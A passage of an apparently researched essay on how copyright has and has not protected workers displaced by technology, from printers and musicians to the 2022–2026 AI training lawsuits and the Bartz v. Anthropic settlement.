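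In *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. National Labor Relations Board* (1953), the US Supreme Court ruled for the union because the printers had actually set the type. The ruling covered most of the industry, since the association's members accounted for more than 90 per cent of daily and Sunday newspaper circulation, according to the opinion. Justice Douglas dissented because he could not see how setting type only to throw it away was a service to a newspaper. On the same day, the Court let the musicians' union press an Ohio theatre to hire a local orchestra that the theatre did not want.

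In 1974 the New York branch of the printers' union gave up this power. It agreed to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* automate their typesetting in exchange for lifetime jobs for about 1,800 printers. The *Times* stopped using metal type in 1978.

Dockworkers on the Pacific coast had made a similar bargain in 1960. Gangs loaded ships largely by hand, and union rules fixed the size of each gang and the weight of each load. The union gave up many of these rules. In return, the employers promised not to lay off fully registered men and agreed to pay about $29 million over five and a half years for guaranteed wages and early retirement. Casual dockworkers got no such guarantee. The $29 million was more than six times what record companies had paid into the musicians' first fund, and it covered a much smaller workforce.

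Printers and dockworkers could win these terms because employers needed them while the new machines were arriving. Their unions also controlled who could do the work, so each agreement could specify whom it protected. Authors had neither advantage. They worked for many publishers, anyone could compete with them, and most could not legally join together to refuse work.

Copyright gave authors leverage that printers and dockworkers lacked. A copyright owner can sue a company that never hired her over work she finished years ago, even if nobody needs her to write anything new. In 2018, freelance writers collected money for articles that newspapers had published decades earlier. A dockworker could bargain only with the companies that employed him, and once he left the port he had no labor to withhold.

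### Whose work the machine copied

Musicians made the records that replaced them, as their union's president, James Petrillo, complained. A record player needs someone's performance and a piano roll needs someone's tune, but most workers who face a new machine have not supplied it with anything. A crane, for example, does not need a copy of anything a dockworker has made.

In 1891 the printers' union used copyright law against foreign competition. Around the same time, newspapers adopted the Linotype, a typesetting machine with a keyboard. The union had no copyright claim against the machine, because it copied nothing that printers owned, so the union insisted that its own members run it.

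Tang describes a more recent case, from 2017, in which critics accused Spotify of filling its mood playlists with "fake artists". These were real musicians who had made ambient tracks on commission, and Spotify did not deny that their music might cost it less to play. Other musicians could lose listeners and royalties to the cheaper tracks, but they had no copyright claim because nobody had copied their recordings.

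Whether a technology needs existing work therefore predicts whether someone will have a copyright claim, but not whether the displaced workers will. A right over film soundtracks would have helped the few musicians who recorded them, but not the thousands who had lost their jobs playing in theatres.

Copying can also weaken a strike. A strike withholds only future work, so record companies could hold out for a time during the musicians' recording bans of 1942 and 1948 by selling music they had stockpiled. A right over recordings could have covered the stockpile too, but only if the musicians had kept that right when they signed their contracts.

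### Who wrote the statutes

American copyright statutes have mostly come from negotiations among the industries they affect. Litman (1989), in *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change*, traces the practice to 1905, when the Librarian of Congress called a series of meetings in New York to redraft the law. He invited groups that already benefited from the existing law, including authors, publishers and libraries. He also invited the printers' unions, because the 1891 Act protected their jobs. Litman lists no organisation of performing musicians among those invited.

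The Librarian did not invite the makers of piano rolls and records either, although one phonograph representative attended anyway. The resulting bill gave composers and music publishers full control over both products. The manufacturers objected so strongly that Congress was soon considering four rival versions. In 1908 a songwriters' representative suggested that the two sides negotiate. The chairman of the House committee promised that a bill they agreed on would pass, and the two-cent licence followed.

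The printers' union also negotiated and agreed to exempt foreign-language books from the rule requiring American typesetting. The music teachers and dance musicians whose livelihoods Sousa had described to the public had no representative at these talks.

According to Litman, Congress came to judge a bill by whether the interested groups agreed on it, rather than by whether it was good. Each group gave something up only in exchange for something else, so the burdens tended to fall on those absent from the talks, who could include new industries. The film industry had taken no part, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled against the Kalem Company for filming *Ben Hur* without permission. Kalem paid the book's publisher $25,000. Litman also understands why Congress kept using this method, since the negotiators knew their industries and a bill was much easier to pass when no organised group opposed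 it.

Organisation also mattered in international negotiations. Aguilar, summarising research by the historian Rasmus Fleischer, explains that the record companies were few and had a single federation, while musicians included orchestra employees, freelance soloists, part-time jazz players and amateurs, who wanted different things.

Cuba, by contrast, stayed out of the 1961 Rome Convention on performers' rights. Aguilar reports that a 1997 Cuban labour regulation requires record companies to pay performers 10 per cent of sales of physical recordings. So a country can make record companies pay musicians without giving the musicians a form of copyright. But the Cuban rule helps only musicians who make recordings, and it pays them nothing when someone plays those recordings in public.

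Wealth and organisation explain court rulings less well than they explain statutes. Six freelance writers beat the *New York Times* in the Supreme Court. The film studios lost to Sony, and the big American book publishers gained no more from the litigation over Google's book scanning than the authors did.

### Why so many disputes ended in a payment

*Copyright's Communications Policy* (Wu, 2004) interprets much of copyright law as a way of managing competition between companies that distribute works. When a newcomer has a cheaper or better technology, an established distributor can try to stop the newcomer by denying it the works it needs, or let it operate and take a share of the money. Both sides spend heavily on lawyers and lobbying because neither can predict what the government will do.

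On this account, the piano-roll ruling of 1908 made a settlement easier by reducing uncertainty. Publishers had learned that the courts would not give them control over rolls, and manufacturers still feared that Congress might, so both could accept a two-cent royalty. Congress later used compulsory licences for other technologies, including cable television. By 1997, cable operators had paid about $2.3 billion to retransmit broadcasts.

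Settlement could take decades, as it did when songwriters and radio stations fought over fees for playing songs. The songwriters' society, ASCAP, demanded payment in the early 1920s. In 1923 the broadcasters formed a trade association, which first tried to get radio exempted from copyright. That failed, and the courts sided with ASCAP. Most stations were paying by the early 1930s, but they still persuaded ten states to pass laws against ASCAP, which the federal courts struck down. In 1941 they boycotted its songs and played music that was out of copyright or came from a new society of their own. ASCAP settled with the Justice Department that year. A revised settlement in 1950 required ASCAP to license its songs on terms Wu compares to a compulsory licence.

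Some copyright disputes ended without an agreed payment. The record companies turned down Napster's offer. The *New York Times* deleted freelancers' articles rather than pay for them. Sony paid the film studios nothing, and the very large damages it could have owed may have helped it win. *29th Annual BTLJ BCLT Spring Symposium* (Tushnet, 2026), a set of conference notes, records the view that the Supreme Court was reluctant to expose Sony to statutory damages for every infringement by its customers.

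Payments also ended labour disputes, including the American recording bans and the negotiations on the Pacific docks. Copyright payments differed in who received them. Wu's account explains well how authors, distributors and consumers divided the money, but it does not cover a dance band that neither owns nor distributes anything. It also does not explain needletime, which British record companies kept up partly because they needed the union's members.

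### Whether "theft" persuaded anyone

Composers accused phonograph and player-piano companies of theft. A model letter to Congress from around 1908 complained that the companies had "stolen bodily" the writer's compositions, and asked for protection against "such robbery". The manufacturers responded by complaining about monopoly. G. Howlett Davis, an inventor, described an octopus with the Aeolian Company as its head, the music publishers as its body and the composers as its suckers. Congress responded to both complaints by giving composers a payment but preventing any one company from controlling the songs.

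Complaining of theft helped composers in 1909, but the same complaint often failed for others. Performers could say just as fairly that radio stations were taking their work, yet none of their bills in Congress became law. Film studios warned about the video recorder but did not get it banned.

Open appeals to save jobs sometimes succeeded. The printing unions won their 1982 extension of the manufacturing clause by warning of lost jobs. This explanation has the least support of the five. Winners and losers alike used both kinds of argument, and having organised allies seems to have mattered more.

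### Copyright as labour policy

The five explanations treat copyright as a substitute for labour law. Tang sees copyright as already a kind of labour law because of how it divides work and capital between creators and companies. A creator who owns her work can earn from it for decades. If the company owns it instead, she depends on wages, and the company keeps an asset it can sell again without her.

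The first American copyright statute, in 1790, gave rights only to authors, so a company had to obtain them by contract. The Act of 1909, which gave composers their two-cent royalty, also recognised employers as the original owners of copyright in their employees' work, including the work of staff writers.

The 1976 Act came from a similar division. According to Tushnet, publishers, songwriters and authors' groups settled the main terms in April 1965 after hard bargaining. Under those terms, companies could own certain commissioned works by freelancers from the outset. In exchange, authors who had signed away other works gained the right to cancel the transfer after several decades. Congress intended this right to help authors who had sold their work cheaply before anyone knew what it was worth.

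Two cases show how much money can depend on these rules. Jack Kirby drew many of Marvel's best-known comic-book characters as a freelancer in the 1950s and 1960s. Tang recounts that in 2013 a federal appeals court acknowledged that the arrangement had been unbalanced and had underpaid him. The court still held that Marvel owned the work because it had prompted and supervised it and taken the financial risk, so Kirby's heirs had no rights to reclaim. Victor Miller, who wrote the film *Friday the 13th*, belonged to the Writers Guild, which bargains for employees. But in 2021 the same court decided that copyright law used a narrower definition of an employee, so Miller could take back his American rights in the script.

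Unions can also bargain for part of what copyright gives to employers. The Writers Guild's contract requires Hollywood studios to pay writers again when a film or programme is reused, and leaves writers some rights in original stories. One television writer told Tang that copyright had nothing to do with his job because the studio owned everything, but his repeat payments depended on the studio having exclusive rights to sell.

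Some of Tang's evidence is weaker. California refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and it also has more trade-secret lawsuits than any other state. Tang infers that employers use trade-secret law to keep workers from leaving. That may be true, but California also has unusually many technology companies, which would produce many such lawsuits anyway.

Tang's argument explains how the law treats people who made something a company wants to keep using, but it explains less about displacement. Kirby and Miller had both done the work, and the question was who owned it. A musician whom nobody hires has produced no work whose ownership could be disputed. *Copyright alone cannot protect the future of creative work* (Brookings, 2025) predicts that the deeper conflict over AI will be between media companies and their own workers, where the company usually owns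 the copyright.

### The disputes compared

| Dispute | Who lost work | Who held the right | Route | Outcome for workers | Outcome for the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US book printing, 1891–1986 | Typesetters, if work went abroad | Authors and publishers | Condition on copyright | Some protected work, amount disputed | Machines unaffected |
| Piano rolls and records, 1906–09 | Teachers and dance musicians, by Sousa's prediction | Composers and publishers | Courts, then statute | Nothing | Spread at two cents a copy |
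| Songs on US radio, 1923–50 | Nobody identified | Songwriters and publishers | Courts, boycott, antitrust | No jobs at issue | Spread under blanket licences |
| US sound film, 1926–34 | Theatre musicians | No right for the musicians | Publicity campaign | Most lost their jobs | Spread quickly |
| Records on US radio, 1935–40 | Some studio musicians | Star performers, briefly | Courts | Almost nothing | Stations kept playing records |
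| International treaty, 1933–61 | Café and restaurant musicians | Record companies, in some countries | Labour plan, then neighbouring rights | Possible payment if they had recorded | No limit on use |
| US recording bans, 1942–48 | Theatre and other live musicians | No right for the musicians | Strikes | Fund for paid concerts | Recording resumed |
| British needletime, 1946–89 | Live musicians | Record companies | Union deal backed by copyright | Jobs and funds until 1989 | Airtime limited for decades |
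| US photocopying, 1968–95 | Possibly typists | Journal publishers | Courts, then licences | Nothing | Kept, with some fees |
| Betamax, 1976–84 | Nobody identified | Film studios | Courts | No jobs at issue | Kept, with no fee |
| Digital audio tape, 1990–92 | Nobody identified | Record companies, publishers, songwriters | Levy | Session players got a sliver | Sold poorly |
| Napster, 1999–2001 | Record-shop staff, later | Record companies and publishers | Courts | Nothing | Service closed, file sharing continued |
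| Newspaper databases, 1990s–2018 | Freelancers lost fees, not jobs | Freelancers | Courts | One payment, then worse contracts | Kept, with gaps |
| Google Books, 2005–15 | Nobody identified | Authors and publishers | Courts | No jobs at issue | Search kept |
| Pacific docks, 1960 | Dockworkers | Nobody | Union agreement | Guaranteed pay, early retirement | Spread freely |
| New York typesetting, 1974 | Printers | Nobody | Union agreement | About 1,800 jobs for life | Replaced metal type |

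Whenever workers facing displacement got jobs or substantial payments, a union had bargained or lobbied for them. In Britain, a copyright held by someone else also helped the union. No group of displaced workers in the table won lasting support through its own copyright.

These cases are a biased sample. Most are well known because they produced a court ruling, a statute or a long strike, and most were included here because they involved copying. Telephone operators and lift attendants lost their jobs to machines in far greater numbers than theatre musicians did, without any comparable fight over copyright. Copyright was never the usual route for displaced workers in general, and was common only where a machine reproduced writing, music or film.

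The sample probably also makes new technology look harder to stop than it was. Litman notes that businesses with an uncertain position under copyright law have had trouble raising money. A company that gave up for that reason before selling anything would have left no lawsuit to study.

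## How lawsuits turned AI competition into a copyright claim, 2022 to 2026

AI models that generate text, images or music compete with the people whose work they were trained on, but most of what the models produce is new, and copyright does not protect style. But a developer has to copy existing pictures to build an image generator, and an illustrator who owns the copyright in some of those pictures can sue over the copies.

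Programmers brought one of the first such lawsuits in November 2022, over an AI tool that writes code. In January 2023 three illustrators, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI and two other companies over image generators. In their complaint, they said they wanted to end the infringement before their "professions are eliminated by a computer program powered entirely by their hard ...". Like Sousa in 1906, the illustrators complained about lost work and unpaid copying, but only the copying gave them a right to sue.

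In its September 2023 complaint against OpenAI, the Authors Guild said the company's copying had turned writers' books into "engines of their own destruction". Petrillo had said much the same about records, although his musicians had agreed to make them.

### Where a model copies

Developers first collect training material by buying and scanning books, copying web pages or downloading files from pirate libraries. Claims about collection usually concern piracy. Suno, which makes a music generator, admitted in court that its training data included essentially all music files of reasonable quality on the open internet. The record companies suing Suno also accused it of getting around YouTube's copy protection, which is a separate violation under American law.

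The developer then stores the material, removes duplicates and cleans it up. Some companies keep the files long after they finish training a model, and a copyright owner can argue that keeping a permanent library needs its own justification.

During training, software splits the text into short pieces called tokens. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions the software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. A music model can learn in much the same way from short slices of sound. The computers make working copies of whole works throughout training. The model would still run if the developer deleted every book after training ended.

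Finally, copying can occur in the output. The *New York Times*'s complaint of December 2023 included long passages of its articles that an OpenAI model had reproduced almost word for word. Some chatbots also fetch web pages while answering a question and repeat parts of them, which can infringe copyright even if the training was lawful.

Developers can avoid piracy claims by buying copies, and they can reduce claims about output by filtering what the model produces. Neither step makes the model a weaker competitor. Copyright owners can charge for training or refuse to allow it only if training itself requires a licence, so most of the argument has been about whether training is fair use.

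### Bartz and Kadrey

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in northern California answered that question two days apart. One case concerned Anthropic's Claude and the other Meta's Llama, both language models trained on books.

| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | William Alsup | Vince Chhabria |
| Authors suing | Three, on behalf of a proposed class | Thirteen |
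| Source of the books | Over 7 million pirated copies, plus printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned | Pirate libraries |
| Training | Fair use | Fair use on the evidence given |
| Pirated copies | Not fair to keep in a permanent library | Fair to download for training |
| Competition from new works | Irrelevant | Could defeat fair use, but unproven |

Both judges found training highly transformative, meaning it gave the books a new purpose. *Novel Ruling Offers Framework for ‘Fair Use’ of Copyrighted Material* (Winters and Mechling, 2025), a law firm's note to clients, reports that Alsup called it "quintessentially transformative". Neither group of authors showed that readers were getting their books from the models. The authors suing Anthropic did not claim that its model had given users infringing copies, and experts could get no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of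 Llama.

That may not hold for every book. Cooper and colleagues, whom Sag cites in his brief, found that one version of Llama had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel but very little of most books they tested. An author's chance of proving direct copying may therefore depend on how famous the book is.

The judges disagreed about piracy because they divided the copying differently. Alsup treated Anthropic's permanent library as a separate use from training, so the value of training could not excuse it. Anthropic later settled that part of the case. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training and judged them by that purpose, though he left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others.

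They disagreed more sharply about competition. The authors suing Anthropic said its model would produce a flood of competing works. Alsup answered that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well, which would also lead to many competing works. He held that this was not the kind of "competitive or creative displacement that concerns the Copyright Act". The judges who ruled against Gloucester's schoolmasters in 1410 had taken the same view of a competing school.

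Chhabria called the schoolchildren comparison an "inapt analogy". A child who learns to write may one day write a few books, but one person with a language model can produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He thought Alsup had given too little weight to market harm, which Chhabria considered the most important of the four fair-use factors.

### How market dilution would work

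Under Chhabria's theory of market dilution, a court would count as harm the sales a copied book loses to works the model generates, even if those works copy nothing from it. His example was biographies of Lyndon Johnson. Robert Caro's would probably keep selling because so many readers want that particular book, but a flood of AI-written biographies could ruin the market for lesser-known ones. The U.S. Copyright Office had accepted a similar theory in a draft report a month earlier.

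Selling a cheaper substitute for books would still be lawful. But if a company had copied books to make the substitute, an American court could reject its fair-use defence because the substitute took the books' readers. The books' copyright owners could seek damages or an injunction against the copying.

The theory covers only part of what a writer might lose. Suppose a romance novelist sells 2,000 copies of her old books a year and gets $8,000 from her publisher for each new one. AI-written romances take 500 of the yearly sales, and the publisher drops her. If the developer trained its model on her old books, a court could count the 500 lost sales against it. The lost $8,000 would be harder to count, because the model could not have copied a book she never wrote. A ghostwriter who had sold her rights could not sue over either loss.

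A developer could also train only on licensed books and books whose copyright has expired. If the resulting model wrote equally popular romances, the novelist would lose just as much but have no copyright claim. A court applying the theory would therefore need to separate the harm caused by copying the protected books from the harm that would have happened anyway.

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* barely mentioned dilution and offered no evidence of it. They argued mainly that Llama could reproduce parts of their books and that Meta owed them licence fees. Chhabria rejected the first argument on the facts and the second as circular. Meta's expert had analysed the books' sales and found no effect from Llama. Fair use is a defence, so Meta had to prove it, but the plaintiffs needed some evidence to counter Meta's.

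Chhabria said the outcome meant only that these authors had made the wrong arguments, not that Meta's training was lawful. He expected that companies would often need to pay for books, and would find a way to do so if the books were as valuable to them as they claimed. Neither his remarks nor Alsup's ruling binds other judges. The lack of evidence may also reflect when the case was decided. Models released since 2025 write much better than the versions of Llama in Chhabria's case, so old sales figures are weak evidence of the competition authors face now.

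### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first American appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training considered a much smaller system, a legal search engine made by Ross Intelligence. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded the company after entering a competition to build something with IBM's Watson. Lawyers could ask the search engine a question in ordinary language and get passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which are free to copy.

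To train its AI, Ross needed examples of legal questions matched with good and bad answers, according to the Third Circuit federal appeals court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). A contractor called LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos to supply them. Each memo had a question and four to six passages, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

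For many of the questions, the writers used headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. A headnote is a summary of one point of law from an opinion, written by Westlaw's editors and usually no more than 800 characters long. Westlaw links each headnote to the relevant passage, and the writers most often labelled that passage "great". Ross therefore used the editors' wording and, in many cases, their judgement about which passage answered the question.

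Ross wanted to replace Westlaw and advertised direct comparisons with it. Some law firms switched. According to the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, Ross had earlier asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

In 2023 Bibas left most of the case for a jury, but in February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* recounts. He compared 2,830 headnotes with the matching questions and the original opinions, and decided that no reasonable juror could doubt that LegalEase had copied 2,243 of the headnotes.

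According to a client note from the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), Bibas found that the nature of the headnotes and the amount copied favoured Ross, whose users never saw a headnote, but that the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market favoured Thomson Reuters. He counted harm to a potential market for training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had itself used the data. Four months later, Chhabria refused to count that kind of loss.

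The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that headnotes are original because the editors have to choose what to include and how to phrase it. Ross had argued that training was a different use from publishing headnotes. She replied that the training was only a step towards a competing service and was "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

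The court also limited its ruling. Ross's system returned existing passages rather than writing new text, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Bibas had said the same in 2025. Sag complained in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) that Bibas never explained why the difference mattered. The ruling does not bind the courts in New York and California that are hearing the main cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

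Advocates disagree about the importance of *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, takes the view its title suggests. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to their work, argues that the judges got the merger doctrine wrong. That doctrine denies copyright protection to wording when there are only a few ways to state an idea. The argument is somewhat persuasive for headnotes, because Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's own language.

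The ruling should help newspapers more than novelists. A chatbot that answers questions about the news may replace visits to a newspaper's website, much as Ross hoped to replace Westlaw. A novelist would find it harder to argue that a general-purpose model exists to replace any particular novel.

Ross had closed in January 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued it, saying it could not afford both the lawsuit and the business. Thomson Reuters has trained its own AI search tool on the headnotes. No Westlaw editor is known to have lost a job to Ross. The ruling would not help an editor who lost a job to Thomson Reuters's software, because the company owns the headnotes its editors write.

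### National security as a defence

In March 2026, while the appeal was pending, Ross sent the judges a letter about Anthropic's legal dispute with the Defense Department. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that Ross cited the dispute as proof that the government "heavily relies on AI models", and called fair use in training "paramount" to national security. OpenAI had made a broader version of the argument to the White House a year earlier, saying that America would lose the AI race if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not.

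Ross later also sent the judges a Justice Department statement on AI. Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The Third Circuit still ruled against Ross, though the case was a poor test of the argument because Ross was defunct and its product was a legal search engine.

Courts can consider the public benefit of copying, as the Court of Claims did in 1973 when it worried about harm to medical research. But national security is a reason to let companies train models, not a reason to let them train for free, because a compulsory licence would also keep training legal. When the government copies a work, or a contractor does so with its consent, a federal statute already lets the copyright owner claim reasonable compensation from the United States but not stop the copying. Williams & Wilkins used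 that statute to sue over photocopying at the medical libraries.

The argument would be stronger if AI developers could not get licences at the scale that frontier AI requires. Sag thinks they can't, at least for material from across the internet. The Copyright Alliance cites existing licences as evidence that they can.

### The consolidated case against OpenAI

In April 2025 a dozen similar cases against OpenAI, some also against Microsoft, went to a single judge, Sidney Stein in Manhattan. They include suits by the Authors Guild and the *New York Times*. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use and related claims without a trial (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). He had not ruled by mid-November.

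*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news publishers are claiming damages over 10.8 million works. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, the total would be $8.1 billion. It could be much lower, because works registered too late would not qualify and the law counts a compilation as one work. Damages that large may still make a judge cautious, as the possible damages in the Sony case perhaps did.

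On 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and organisations outside the case. The United States government filed one in favour of fair use. Library associations, technology trade groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, also supported OpenAI and Microsoft. Publishers, record companies and music publishers supported the plaintiffs.

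OpenAI published extracts from 20 of the briefs on 30 October under the title "Fair use benefits everyone". The extracts included one from Sag, who says in his brief that he supports neither party, but none from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Wikimedia told the court that training ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If Stein agrees, OpenAI could keep its models but still owe money for reproducing fetched pages in answers.

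The Copyright Alliance (2026) relies heavily on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which was based on a photograph. The Court held that licensing the portrait to a magazine was not transformative enough, because a magazine could have used the photograph for the same purpose. The Alliance argues that this undermines the earlier rulings that OpenAI cites, including Google Books. OpenAI's supporters see training as analysis, since nobody reads the copies. Stein will have to decide whether to focus on how OpenAI uses the copies during training or on the finished product it sells.

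The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the two branches of the Writers Guild filed a joint brief for the plaintiffs. If the same rule applied to Hollywood, studios would own most of the rights at stake, not the unions' members, but the unions still have a good reason to support it. If a studio can refuse to license its films for training, the unions can bargain over whether it does, and the Writers Guild's 2023 contract reserved the right to object to studios using writers' scripts for training. British musicians used record companies' rights in a similar way under needletime, but they had an agreement with the companies, while the American unions have only filed a brief in this case.

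### Whether copyright can cover a collective loss

Several briefs for OpenAI oppose the market dilution theory. Sag argues that individual rights are a poor fit for "speculative collective harms", which is the objection that matters most for displaced workers. If AI-written novels reduce every novelist's sales by a tenth, no novelist can easily show that copying her book caused her loss, because the developer could have left out any one book without noticeably changing the model.

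The plaintiffs also have support from economists, including the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, who joined a brief in their favor. Joshua Gans, a professor of strategic management, filed in support of OpenAI. The economic case for counting collective harm is that copyright exists to make it worthwhile for people to write. A court that considers each book alone may see no damage from any single act of copying, even if the copying as a whole reduces every author's income.

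A class action partly answers Sag's argument, because the court can consider the effect of copying all the class's books together. But the plaintiffs would still have to show that a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would do noticeably less harm, and a developer could try to rebut this by building one.

Sag's objection is also a stronger argument against the remedy than against the claim that the harm exists. Damages would not go to ghostwriters or staff illustrators, because they own none of the copied works. A judge who rules against OpenAI also cannot create a fund like the American musicians' fund unless the parties agree to it.

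### Lyrics, photographs and copies inside a model

The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic over song lyrics in 2023. In March 2026 they asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that the company had infringed the copyrights in the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's output, according to *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), a page on the case-tracking site PayAuthors. Anthropic replied that training was fair use and that users were responsible for any lyrics in Claude's answers.

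Anthropic also said it had no particular need for these lyrics. The publishers replied that a company cannot justify copying something it did not need, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). A developer that calls a work essential helps its owner argue for payment, but calling the work dispensable weakens the developer's justification for copying it.

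Lee heard the arguments on 21 October 2026 but did not rule. She seemed open to the argument that training is fair use, and suggested that new lyrics mixing elements of old ones might also be fair, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another hearing nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output in dispute. On 4 November a judge dismissed the publishers' claims in a second lawsuit, covering more than 20,000 songs, but allowed them to amend their complaint.

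European judges have focused more on whether a finished model contains copies. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, but dropped its main training claim because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the model was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over images that reproduced its watermark.

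A week later a Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about language models. GEMA, the German society that licenses songs for composers, lyricists and publishers, had shown that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model's weights contained the lyrics and so were a copy of them, even though nobody could read the lyrics in the weights. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output.

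Both were first-instance rulings, and the evidence differed, since GEMA could show the model reproducing the lyrics. But the judges also disagreed about whether something people cannot read can be a copy, the question that had divided Day and Holmes over piano rolls in 1908. Under the London ruling, a developer that trains a model abroad does not infringe British copyright merely by supplying the weights in Britain. Under the Munich ruling, German owners can object to a model trained anywhere if it has memorised their songs. Neither ruling helps a songwriter who loses commissions to a model that has memorised none of her songs.

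## Who gets paid: AI settlements, licences and new statutes

No American appeals court has decided whether training a generative model requires a licence, but AI companies have started paying copyright owners. In the largest payment so far, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claim in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The money goes to the copyright owners of books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror.

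### What the Bartz settlement pays

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from William Alsup, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works, far fewer than the 7 million pirated copies Anthropic had kept. Many of those copies were duplicates, and others did not meet the settlement's conditions.

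The Authors Guild's guide for claimants, *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, lists the conditions a book had to meet. It needed a standard identifying number, and its owner had to have registered the copyright within five years of publication and either within three months of publication or before Anthropic downloaded the book. Some authors missed out because their publishers had never registered their books. Macmillan offered to pay its authors what they had lost as a result.

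By April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3 per cent of the list. The payment for one book, based on the amounts in the court's order, works out as follows:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500 million |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101.6 million |
| Expenses, reserve for future costs and awards to the named authors | −$20.9 million |
| Left to distribute | $1,377.5 million |
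| Divided by 440,490 works | about $3,127 a book |
| Author's half, if a trade publisher still has the book in print | about $1,564 |

Interest and the final costs will change these figures slightly. Authors who self-published, or who got their rights back from a publisher, receive the whole amount. For other trade and university press books, the default is an equal split between author and publisher, and co-authors divide the author's half. Textbooks have no default split, so the author's share depends on the contract.

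The first instalment, due in the week of 23 November 2026, was $2,203.56 a book, so an author with a half share would get $1,101.78. The rest will follow Anthropic's last payment into the fund, which is due within 30 days of the company's stock-market listing that month. Some publishers have claimed more than their share. *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), from the authors' watchdog site Writer Beware, describes publishers claiming half or all of the money for books whose rights had already returned to the author.

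These payments depend on what someone owned, not on how much work they have lost. A novelist who used to receive $8,000 for each new book will get a one-time payment of about $6,250 if four of her older titles are on the list and still in print. A writer whose first book came out after Anthropic's downloads in 2021 and 2022 will get nothing, however much work she loses to Claude.

### What Anthropic may still do

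Owners of the listed books gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying, including any copying for training. They kept the right to sue over what its models produce and over anything the company did on or after 25 August 2025. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. The company told the court it had not used them to train any model it released commercially.

Some authors asked Martínez-Olguín to order the deletion of Anthropic's models, a ban on training with scanned books, or a licensing scheme. She said these requests went beyond what the settlement could provide. Anthropic therefore keeps its models and can continue buying and scanning printed books, which Alsup had ruled was fair use.

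The Authors Guild points out that Alsup had certified the class only for piracy, so his fair-use ruling on training applied only to the three authors who brought the case. Anthropic said after the approval that the ruling "remains the law today", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), which overstates what a trial judge can decide. Other owners are still suing in separate cases, including the journalist John Carreyrou and the publisher of the *Chicken Soup for the Soul* books, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026).

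The settlement was large for a copyright case, but Anthropic could afford it. In September 2025, the month Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval, the company announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement was less than 1 per cent of that valuation.

### Licences for news and books

News publishers can sell AI companies their archives for training and their current articles for chatbots to fetch when answering questions. Current articles are the better product because the buyer has to keep paying for them. In May 2025 the *New York Times* licensed its journalism to Amazon for both purposes while continuing to sue OpenAI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon would pay $20 million to $25 million a year. That December, Meta signed deals with publishers including CNN, Fox News, *USA Today* and *Le Monde* so that its chatbot could draw on their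 current stories.

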